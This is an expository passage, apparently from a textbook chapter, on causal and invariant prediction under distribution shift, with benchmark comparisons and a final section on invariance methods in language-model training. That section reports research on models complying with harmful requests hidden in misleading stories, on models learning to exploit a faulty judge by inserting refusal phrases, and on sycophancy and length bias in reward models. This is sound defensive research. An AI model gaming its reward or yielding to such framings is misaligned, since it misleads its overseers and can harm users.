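where $M$ now counts only the candidates that survive the first stage. The first term is what regression on the target examples alone would achieve, so a bad collection does little harm. If every margin is large compared with $\log M / n$, the last term disappears and the procedure does as well as the best candidate. The theorem assumes bounded variables and a number of target examples that grows slightly faster than $d$.

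They also proved that, with two candidates separated by a margin $\Delta$ and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target examples, every algorithm has some case in which its excess risk is at least $\Delta/8$ with a fixed positive probability. This holds even with unlimited source data. For two candidates, the upper and lower bounds are therefore both of order $1/n$. It is still unknown whether the factor $\log M$ is necessary for larger collections.

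Causal knowledge can't reliably help, then, when the candidates are too similar for the available labels to separate. Choosing the worse of two candidates loses only $\Delta$, so this matters most when labels are so scarce that even a large $\Delta$ is hard to detect.

The skin cancer example from the same paper shows when this happens. In its numerical version, the two causes and one symptom shift by $t$ in the target, while the other symptom's mechanism stays fixed. These are the target errors of the predictors trained on source data:

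| Features used | Target error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | $1$ |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ |
| All four features | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

Using all the features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Near that point the last two rules have almost equal errors, so it is hard to tell which is better from a few labels. At $t = 3$ the errors are 0.50 and 1.33, so the choice is much easier. In simulations with medium shifts, four target examples were too few to discard the unstable predictors, and larger collections of feature sets did worse. Eight examples helped considerably. With large shifts, even a collection of all possible feature sets led to an error near 1/2.

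Invariance tests on source data alone could have chosen the wrong set of features here. If two source environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction (ICP) outputs only that cause. It is a real cause, but a predictor that uses it alone fails when the other cause shifts. IRM and V-REx would use all four features, as ERM does.

Kostin and colleagues then tried the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizers and sensors. The device's causal structure is known from its construction. They predicted one sensor's reading, trained on three environments with 10,000 samples each, and tested after an intervention that strongly shifted the distribution. ERM on the source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. The procedure had low error with few target labels, and with more labels it also did better than picking the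 best candidate.

In a harder version, the task was to predict the lamp's brightness from camera images, using features from a pretrained image network. ERM, IRM and group DRO all had high errors and learned almost the same predictor, probably because the three training environments were too similar. The candidates were 21 predictors trained with these methods on different combinations of the environments. Picking the candidate that did best on the target labels could do worse than training on those labels alone. The new procedure avoided this, but its settings came from a rule of thumb that may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the results support the method more than the exact guarantee.

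The researchers also used data on ten genes, where ICP accepted no feature sets, probably because of unmeasured genes and nonlinear effects. They therefore gave the procedure all 512 subsets of the nine predictors. This tests the procedure on choosing among many subsets, but it involves no causal knowledge.

### What the user must know in advance

Each method replaces the assumption of unlimited shifts with some other knowledge:

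| Method | Causal structure | What can shift | Size of the shift | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | Linear model; graph not needed | Directions in which a recorded anchor varied | A limit, set by $\gamma$ | None |
| Worst-case robust risk | Linear model and a bound on the causal weights | Old and new directions | A limit for each kind | None |
| Partial transportability | The graph | A list of mechanisms | No limit needed | None |
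| Choosing among candidates | Optional, to shorten the list of candidates | Optional, for the same reason | No limit needed | Somewhat more than the number of features |

Source data can't confirm the table's entries about future shifts. An analyst can leave out one hospital and choose the $\gamma$ that gives the best predictions for it, but this only helps if the next hospital differs in a similar way. A missing arrow in a graph, or a mechanism wrongly listed as fixed, can make a bound too low, and the training data won't show the error. Target labels are the only entry in the table that provides direct evidence about the new environment, and they have to be collected again if conditions change.

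## How causal and invariant predictors perform on real data

A causal or invariant predictor should do better than an ordinarily trained one if unstable features change enough between environments. Most large comparisons on real data have found no such advantage. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to flaws in the methods or in the tests.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for domain generalization but had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these algorithms with ordinary training (ERM) under identical conditions, using a test suite called DomainBed.

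The suite had seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST that rotates the digits by a different angle in each environment. The other five had more natural environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, while Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras in different places. The researchers held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each test environment and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 neural networks.

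The algorithms included IRM, group DRO and CORAL (which makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments). These were their average accuracies over the seven datasets, under three rules for choosing the settings:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
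| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Spare data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

Under each rule, no algorithm averaged more than one point above ERM. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, scoring 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and accepted that rival algorithms might gain from the same improvements. Some of the progress reported before 2020 probably came from comparing new algorithms with a weak version of ERM.

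IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

### Choosing settings without target data

IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST depended heavily on which data the researchers used to choose its hyperparameters. It was 70.2% when they used data from the test environment, 51.8% when they used held-out data from the training environments, and 36.3% when they left out one training environment at a time.

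If a developer chooses IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the training environments, the best value will often be one that lets the network use color. Choosing it by accuracy on a held-out environment should help in principle, but Colored MNIST has only three environments. With one held out for testing and another for choosing the settings, only one is left for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

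Every rule for choosing an algorithm's settings assumes something about how the target relates to the training data. Choosing them on held-out training data assumes that the two are similar, while choosing them on held-out environments assumes that the target comes from the same population of environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings. They reported results for settings chosen on test data only as a reference, since a developer with labeled target data could train on it instead.

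Even data from the right groups can be misleading if there is too little of it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting a model's reliance on misleading features. In all but one dataset, each minority group had only two examples. Accuracy on the validation data overestimated accuracy on the test data, and for the more complex datasets, selecting settings by validation accuracy sometimes led to the wrong choice. With only two examples, a model that guesses at random between two classes has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so among 20 such models at least one almost certainly will.

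### Comparisons with pretrained models

Large pretrained models make these comparisons harder to interpret, because a supposedly new environment may resemble the pretraining data. DomainBed's main network was pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. On PACS, ERM classified 97.8% of photographs correctly when photographs were the held-out environment, but only 78.0% of cartoons and 79.1% of sketches when those were held out. Pretraining on photographs may explain some of this gap, though photographs may also be easier to classify.

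*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several environments instead of one. This would test the algorithms more cleanly but be less informative for developers, who nearly always start from a pretrained model and mainly want to know whether an invariance penalty improves it.

The evidence up to 2026 gives little reason to expect invariance methods to outperform ERM on real data. In the light-tunnel experiment by Kostin and colleagues, ERM, IRM and group DRO produced almost the same poor predictor from a pretrained network's features. Invariance methods have done no better on tabular data, where pretraining plays a much smaller role.

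### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

DomainBed tested algorithms on images, where nobody can list the causes of a label. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) instead used tables of named features, which allowed a direct test of whether predicting from causes helps. It covered 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which collects datasets with naturally occurring environments.

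The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. The *arguably causal* set contained the causal features plus others that plausibly affected the target, including those that the target might also affect. A feature was *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affected it and it was hard to argue the reverse.

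For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes were anti-causal. The environments were racial groups. Three other tasks had these environments and numbers of features:

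| Task | Environments | Held out for testing | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Levels of education | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features, including decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method over 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on validation data from the training environments. The main results involved about 42,000 models.

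In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using only the causal features came last. Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between environments with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, because the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

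Special-purpose methods did not help. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three related methods, and none of the five methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) labeled any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. The PC algorithm, another method for discovering causes, labeled the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is clearly an effect.

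Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same sets of features for eight of the tasks. They averaged over five random settings per method instead of tuning each one. These were the average accuracies in the new environments:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
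| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost gained 6.8 points when trained on the arguably causal features instead of the causal ones, but only 0.3 more when trained on all the features. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all the features. Most of the gap in the main comparison therefore seems to come from how short the strict causal lists were. In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on those lists often did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal lists are a fairer test of causal prediction, but they gave the best model no advantage over using all the features.

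### Are the causal labels wrong?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features labeled causal were often the least stable in the three datasets with the largest performance gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. Place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had labeled as causes, had some of the largest changes in their relation to income, while many non-causal features hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders.

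A third explanation is that a feature can look unstable by itself and still belong in the causal set. Under the theory, the target's relation to *all* its causes together stays fixed, but its relation to each cause separately need not. The toxin described earlier is a real cause, but its average effect varies with the residents' ages because it harms older people more.

Nastl and Hardt tested how much their causal labels mattered by removing one causal feature at a time, adding one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets of features per task. No subset did significantly better than the full set of features, with rare exceptions in a single task. One or two wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The random subsets are weaker evidence, because the 25 features in the diabetes task have over 33 million subsets, and 500 random ones would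 almost certainly miss the true set of causes.

Subsets of the features beat the full set only on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so even the one case where removing features helped is evidence against predicting from causes. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result.

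### Are important causes missing?

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. For instance, whether a household receives food stamps depends partly on state policies that the data do not include.

This could explain why non-causal features help. In the earlier example where poverty $H$ raises both exposure to a toxin and illness,

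$$X_1 := H + N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + H + N_Y$$

suppose that a table also contains local rents, $R := H + N_R$, with the scale reversed so that a high value means cheap housing. Rent causes neither exposure nor illness. Let $N_R$ have variance 0.25 and the other variables variance 1, and suppose that average poverty is 3 units higher in a new town than in training:

| Rule | Error in training | Error in the poorer town |
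|---|---|---|
| Causal rule, $X_1$ | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Regression on exposure | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Regression on exposure and rent | 1.17 | 1.42 |

Rent works as a partial measurement of the missing cause. Dropping it because it is not causal would make predictions worse in both places.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts in the eight datasets, and for this their evidence is less convincing. They estimated concept shift as the information that the environment provides about the target once the features are known. In seven datasets this came to between 1.88 and 2.13. But the targets are yes-or-no labels, which contain at most one bit of information, so these estimates are impossible. The chain rule of information theory gives another way to calculate the figure from their three other measurements:

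$$\text{concept shift} = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E)$$

Here $E$ is the environment and $I$ measures shared information. The result is between 0.02 and 0.10 for five datasets and 0.42 for the largest, which concerns public health insurance. If the other measurements are accurate, the relation between all the features and the target changed only slightly in most of these tasks.

### Were the shifts too mild?

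A small concept shift would favor using every feature. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation based on

$$y = a x + s\,(b \cdot r) + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the non-causal features and $s = 1$ in training. A model that used everything did better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, and a model that used only $x$ did better when $s$ changed to $-1$.

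If $b \cdot r$ and the noise both have variance 1, the full model's error is $1 + (1-s)^2$ and the causal model's is $1 + s^2$. The causal model therefore does better only when $s$ is below 0.5, meaning the unstable relation has lost more than half its strength. However, the simulation generates $y$ from $r$, so $r$ is a cause of $y$, and changing $s$ changes the target's mechanism. Correlations that come from effects or confounders would have been a better test of the theory.

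Many such correlations seem to have been stable enough in the real data to be useful. Five tasks had anti-causal features, and adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment every time. In the unemployment task, the anti-causal features included hours worked per week and whether a person had worked in the past week. Losing a job reduces both at every level of education, so it is not surprising that they transfer. In two tasks, though, models that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new environment, which the theory predicts can happen.

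Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. They ran simulations in which causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift, and they concluded that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed, but mostly disagree with them about whether this counts against causal methods. I think it does for a developer choosing features, who has to work with data like these.

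### Average accuracy and the worst case

The theorems about causal predictors concern the largest error over a set of environments, but the 16 tasks measure accuracy only in recorded environments. A causal predictor could therefore be less accurate than another predictor in every recorded environment and still have the lower worst-case risk over the full set.

The study only loosely limits how common such cases can be. If its 16 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, finding no win for causal features would be compatible, at the 95% level, with wins in up to 17% of tasks. In the toxin example, bad laboratories at about 5% of hospitals were enough to give the exposure rule a lower average error. Shifts too rare to appear in this study could therefore still matter when mistakes have serious consequences.

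This defense requires a developer to have some reason to expect the rare shift. Nastl and Hardt suggest that a developer may have such a reason when predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, or hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. In both tasks, people know in advance that a particular process will change.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Machine learning papers often assume covariate shift, in which $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ were the most common kind. Their test suite is called WhyShift. The 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods, and reaches the same conclusion.

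They also found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Many of these methods minimize the worst-case risk over an *ambiguity set*, which contains all distributions within some distance of the training data. Model type and settings affected performance more than the set's shape or size did. A generic set may contain the wrong shifts.

A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ favors causal prediction if the mechanism that produces an effect of $Y$ has changed, as when a laboratory's tests become less reliable. It may not if an unrecorded cause or the mechanism of $Y$ itself has changed. Nastl and Hardt think causal relations themselves often vary in social data. Their example is small classes, which improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

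Models that use all the features can still do well when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes often, because the most accurate prediction depends only on which label is more likely. If the chance that a certain kind of household receives food stamps falls from 90% in one state to 60% in another, "yes" is still the best prediction in both, even though a model trained in the first state would badly overestimate the probability in the second.

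Nastl and Hardt offer a similar explanation. They argue that if environments differ only by positive reweighting, the same classifier is best in all of them. This holds when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail when they depend on the label. In the flu example, more cases in January raised a feverish patient's chance of having flu from 30% to 77%, which reversed the best guess.

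### Benchmarks that cannot show a benefit

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern can't test whether a method removes harmful correlations, because using those correlations does no harm there.

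In the example of cows and camels, an animal's shape gives the right label for 82% of the training pictures and the background for 85%. Suppose several classifiers differ only in how often they follow the background when the two disagree:

| Classifier | Training accuracy | New country, background right 84% of the time | New country, background right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows shape | 82% | 82% | 82% |
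| Follows each half the time | 83.5% | 83% | 76% |
| Always follows background | 85% | 84% | 70% |

In the first new country, relying on the background improves accuracy, so an invariance method that worked perfectly would come last. The ranking reverses in the second country. More generally, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* finds that a task is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough outside the training distribution.

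Salaudeen and colleagues examined widely used datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a report on this work from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the audit covered datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS suites. The audit also found misleading correlations in a text dataset of public comments, which suggests that language models need similar tests.

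The report gives a medical example of harm that such benchmarks could miss. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, and it learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If every hospital in a benchmark treats patients before taking the X-ray, the tube will appear to be a reliable feature. The model would then fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

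Average results can also hide failures within a dataset. Suppose 60% of the pictures in a test set have misleading backgrounds. One model is right on 60% of those pictures and 80% of the others. A second model, which was more accurate in training, is right on 55% and 95%. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 71% compared with 68%, even though it does worse on the pictures with misleading backgrounds, which make up most of the test set.

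In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of test examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution have lower accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test examples. A search for a pattern will tend to find it, so the size of the subsets is less persuasive than the recognizable content their examples shared.

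These papers weaken the conclusion that invariance methods don't work, but they don't show that the methods do work or how often harmful shifts occur. Testing only on datasets with harmful shifts would show which method handles those shifts best, but a developer would still need results on unselected datasets to judge whether the protection is worth its drawbacks. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which could provide large shifts that researchers did not design.

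### Where invariance has helped

DomainBed itself contains a modest success. VLCS combines four collections of photographs that show the same kinds of object. An algorithm called DANN, which trains a second network to guess an image's environment and learns features that make guessing difficult, did better than ERM on this dataset under all three rules for choosing settings:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | DANN |
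|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training environments | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Each training environment in turn | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| Spare data from the test environment | 77.8% | 80.1% |

This is probably because the collections differ in style and framing, which reveal little about what an object is, so removing these differences discards little useful information. The first and last gains are each about three times their standard error, though the larger of the two required test data. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with more varied styles, DANN reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 38.4% under the first rule.

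IRM made a larger gain on the smile-detection task described earlier, raising accuracy in the worst test environment from 47.6% to 75.0%. The researchers used gender, the misleading feature, to define the environments, which gave IRM almost exactly the information it needed. With naturally occurring differences between hospitals, anchor regression reduced the squared error in predicting kidney function by only about 1% to 3%.

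Another weakness is that a model that uses only some of the causes can look invariant in training but fail when a missing cause shifts. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) try to fix this in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. Their method learns one representation for use in all environments and another for features specific to each environment. It applies an IRM-style penalty to the first, and requires that the two be independent given the label and together predict as well as the original input. This pushes all the causal information into the first representation if the assumed causal graph is correct.

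On synthetic and real data, TCRI roughly matched other methods in average accuracy and beat them in the worst environment, where the theory predicts a benefit. Nastl and Hardt cite later work by TCRI's developers as promising for recognizing wild animals in the Terra Incognita dataset.

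## Invariance methods in the training of language models

Training data for general-purpose language models rarely come divided by hospital or country. Researchers who apply invariance methods to these models therefore usually treat the *context* of a request as its environment. The context can be the wording, the answer format, a persona, or a surrounding story. If only the context changes, the substance of the response should stay the same. For example, a chatbot should give the same cooking time for an egg whether the user writes formally or in slang.

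A request $z$ and a context $c$ together produce a prompt $g(z, c)$, and the model's policy, meaning its rule for choosing responses, produces a response $y$. If $r$ is the reward that a scoring system gives this response, the risk in context $c$ is the average reward with its sign reversed:

$$R_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(g(z,c),\, y)\right]$$

In this setup, a developer can put the same request into every context, so any systematic difference between the responses must come from the context. Most of the earlier examples lack this control. Two hospitals treat different patients, for instance, so their data may differ for many reasons at once. The drawback is that someone has to think of the contexts and write them.

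### Safety training across contexts

A model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a misleading story. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this inconsistency from Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

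Each request had two kinds of versions. The *anchors* had formats that a program could check, such as multiple choice. The open versions asked for free text, and those for safety requests used adversarial framings. Another language model judged most of the responses to the open versions. Such a judge is less reliable than a program, and a model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes.

V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risk across environments, can do harm in this situation. With one anchor risk $R_a$ and one open risk $R_o$, its objective is

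$$\tfrac12\left(R_a + R_o\right) + \tfrac{\beta}{4}\left(R_a - R_o\right)^2$$

Suppose that $R_a = 0.1$, $R_o = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$, so the objective is 0.70. If the anchor risk $R_a$ rises to 0.4 while the open risk $R_o$ stays at 0.5, the objective falls to 0.475. Training can therefore lower the objective by making the model worse at what it already does well. Wang and colleagues proved that the objective favors such changes whenever $\beta$ exceeds $1/(R_o - R_a)$, which is 2.5 here, as long as some change to the model's parameters raises the anchor risk without affecting the open risk.

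Their alternative, *anchor invariance regularization*, uses the penalty

$$\left(R_o - \mathrm{sg}[R_a]\right)^2$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", means that the training step treats $R_a$ as a fixed number. The penalty now pushes the open risk toward 0.1 and puts no direct pressure on the anchor risk. The anchors could still get worse, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response.

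The penalty also pushes down the open versions' rewards when they are higher than the anchors', on the assumption that the model has found a way to fool the judge. This makes sense only if a given reward means the same thing in both formats. If the open responses really were better, the penalty would make them worse.

To measure consistency, the researchers used *group accuracy*, the share of requests for which the model handles every version correctly. They tested requests involving safety, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. For the "new" prompts below, they used different language models and procedures to write the versions. These are the group accuracies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt:

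| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, familiar | Moral, new | Math, familiar | Math, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 71.2% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 14.7% | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| With V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| With the anchored penalty | 84.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.7% | 61.1% |

All three models trained on the same groups of prompts, so the anchored penalty's advantage doesn't come from training on more versions of each request. V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program can check most answers and the two kinds of version are about equally reliable.

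The V-REx scores on familiar prompts may be unreliable. V-REx scored 35.4% on familiar safety requests, which would be 36.8 out of 104, while the other scores on those requests all correspond to whole numbers. The 35.4% may be an average over several runs or an error. The V-REx scores on new prompts do correspond to whole numbers, and the losses in safety and moral reasoning were smaller on those prompts.

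With a second optimizer, GSPO, the anchored penalty raised group accuracy on new safety prompts from 16.7% to 63.7%. On new math prompts, it lowered group accuracy from 54.9% to 51.3% (62 to 58 of 113 problems), a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Commercial models did poorly on this measure. GPT-5.2 handled 84.2% of the familiar safety prompts correctly but got every version right for only 18.3% of requests. Part of this gap would appear even in a model that ignored context. If it handled each of ten versions correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right only 17% of the time. The trained models had also practiced on these kinds of prompt.

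Wang and colleagues also tested whether the anchors could make up for a very bad judge. They replaced the judge for open responses with a program that gave full marks to any response containing a standard refusal phrase. The model trained with GRPO alone quickly learned to include the phrases, but a stricter judge still often rated its responses unsafe. The model trained with the anchored penalty also got high marks from the faulty program, but it scored much better with the stricter judge. A small amount of reliable scoring in one format therefore seems to have improved behavior in another.

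The protection is still far from complete. An attacker needs only one version of a request to succeed, and the model trained with GRPO and the anchored penalty failed on at least one version of 39% of the new safety requests.

### Demographic details that should not matter

A safety request has the same right response in every context, but the right response to many other requests depends on context. A user's gender shouldn't affect cooking instructions, though it may affect medical advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore required only *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that if an irrelevant demographic detail in the prompt changes, the response should keep the same advice, assumptions and tone, although names and pronouns may differ.

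Researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model sorted the pairs using rules they had developed with experts. For 1,737 pairs, the response should stay the same. For 379, it should differ, as when a user asks for notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either is acceptable.

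The reward model, which scores responses during training, was part of the problem. Demir and colleagues gave it identical responses under both prompts of a pair, and its scores averaged about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white or male person. GRPO cancels this difference because it compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO can't cancel this second difference, so it trains the language model to tailor its responses to each group.

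The researchers compared four ways of reducing the tailoring:

- *Response matching* penalizes differences between the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word under the two prompts. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as pronouns.
- *Reward symmetrization* scores each response under both prompts, after swapping its demographic words, and averages the scores. A response that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5.
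- *Reward expectation matching* penalizes the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts.
- *Transformed reward expectation matching* also compares average rewards, but always under the same prompt.

To see why the last change matters, suppose a model gives men and women identical advice. The reward model's general preference still produces a gap of about 0.24 points, which plain reward matching would try to close by making the advice to men worse or the advice to women better. The transformed version takes the responses written for men, changes their wording to refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the responses written for women. The 0.24 points then affect both sets equally. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the responses to them, and $\tau$ the swap of demographic words, the penalty is

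$$\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\right)^2$$

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, which left it fairly even-handed but not very helpful. They then applied reinforcement learning with each method, using only pairs in which the response should stay the same.

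Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and less even-handed. The trained model had the largest demographic gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient should get priority for a transplant. Three language-model judges also gave its free-text responses the lowest scores for consistent substance, consistent tone, equal assumptions about people's abilities, and avoiding unnecessary remarks about race or gender.

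All four methods slowed the growth of the demographic gap, but none prevented it. They reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on prompts without demographic details, so there was no sign of a general loss of quality. Transformed reward matching got the best scores from the judges. Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse in free text. There the model inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar responses, which forced-choice tests alone would not have detected.

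Training for invariance could also make a model ignore details that matter. In a separate experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on all three types of pair but applied the penalty only where the response should stay the same. Response quality did not drop on the pairs that called for different responses. The method depends on correct labels, and they acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about when a demographic detail is relevant.

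### Reward models that ignore length and style

A reward model can rely on unstable features. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one to the other. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its scores for the two responses, it predicts that the first wins with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Longer responses often win, perhaps because they contain more useful information, so the reward model may learn to favor length itself. A language model trained with that reward model then learns to write long responses.

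One remedy is to specify the misleading feature, such as response length, and penalize the reward model for depending on it. Ideally, a developer would compare versions of a response that differ only in length, but such versions are hard to write. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead group responses by length and penalize differences between the groups' score distributions. They describe this independence between score and length as necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

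Their test of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, shows that it isn't always necessary either. In this test, a phrase telling users that they are right opened the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. A reward model that ignores the phrase and gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it. The penalty would therefore count against this model even though it is already invariant. A second version of the method avoids this by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

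The second version of the penalty did better than the first. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 62.6% under the first version and 19.8% under the second. But this measure can exaggerate the improvement. Even if every response had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts.

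The second version also had mixed effects on accuracy when Wang and colleagues used it to train models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They had filtered the data so that, for instance, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. On restaurant reviews, the second version almost eliminated the bias and raised accuracy above 97% in every category. On movie reviews, it also reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%. The first version raised accuracy on movie reviews to 88% but removed less of the bias.

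Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the misleading features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that a response's true quality depends only on the question and a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, creates extra training data in three steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good.
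2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and train the reward model to score the two answers equally.

The third step is needed because a more accurate answer is often longer too. Neither answer is any use for the unrelated question, so a difference in their scores must come from something like length or style. If $\Delta$ is this difference, the loss for such a pair is

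$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six setups tested, and on difficult chat in three, though never by more than 3.4 points.

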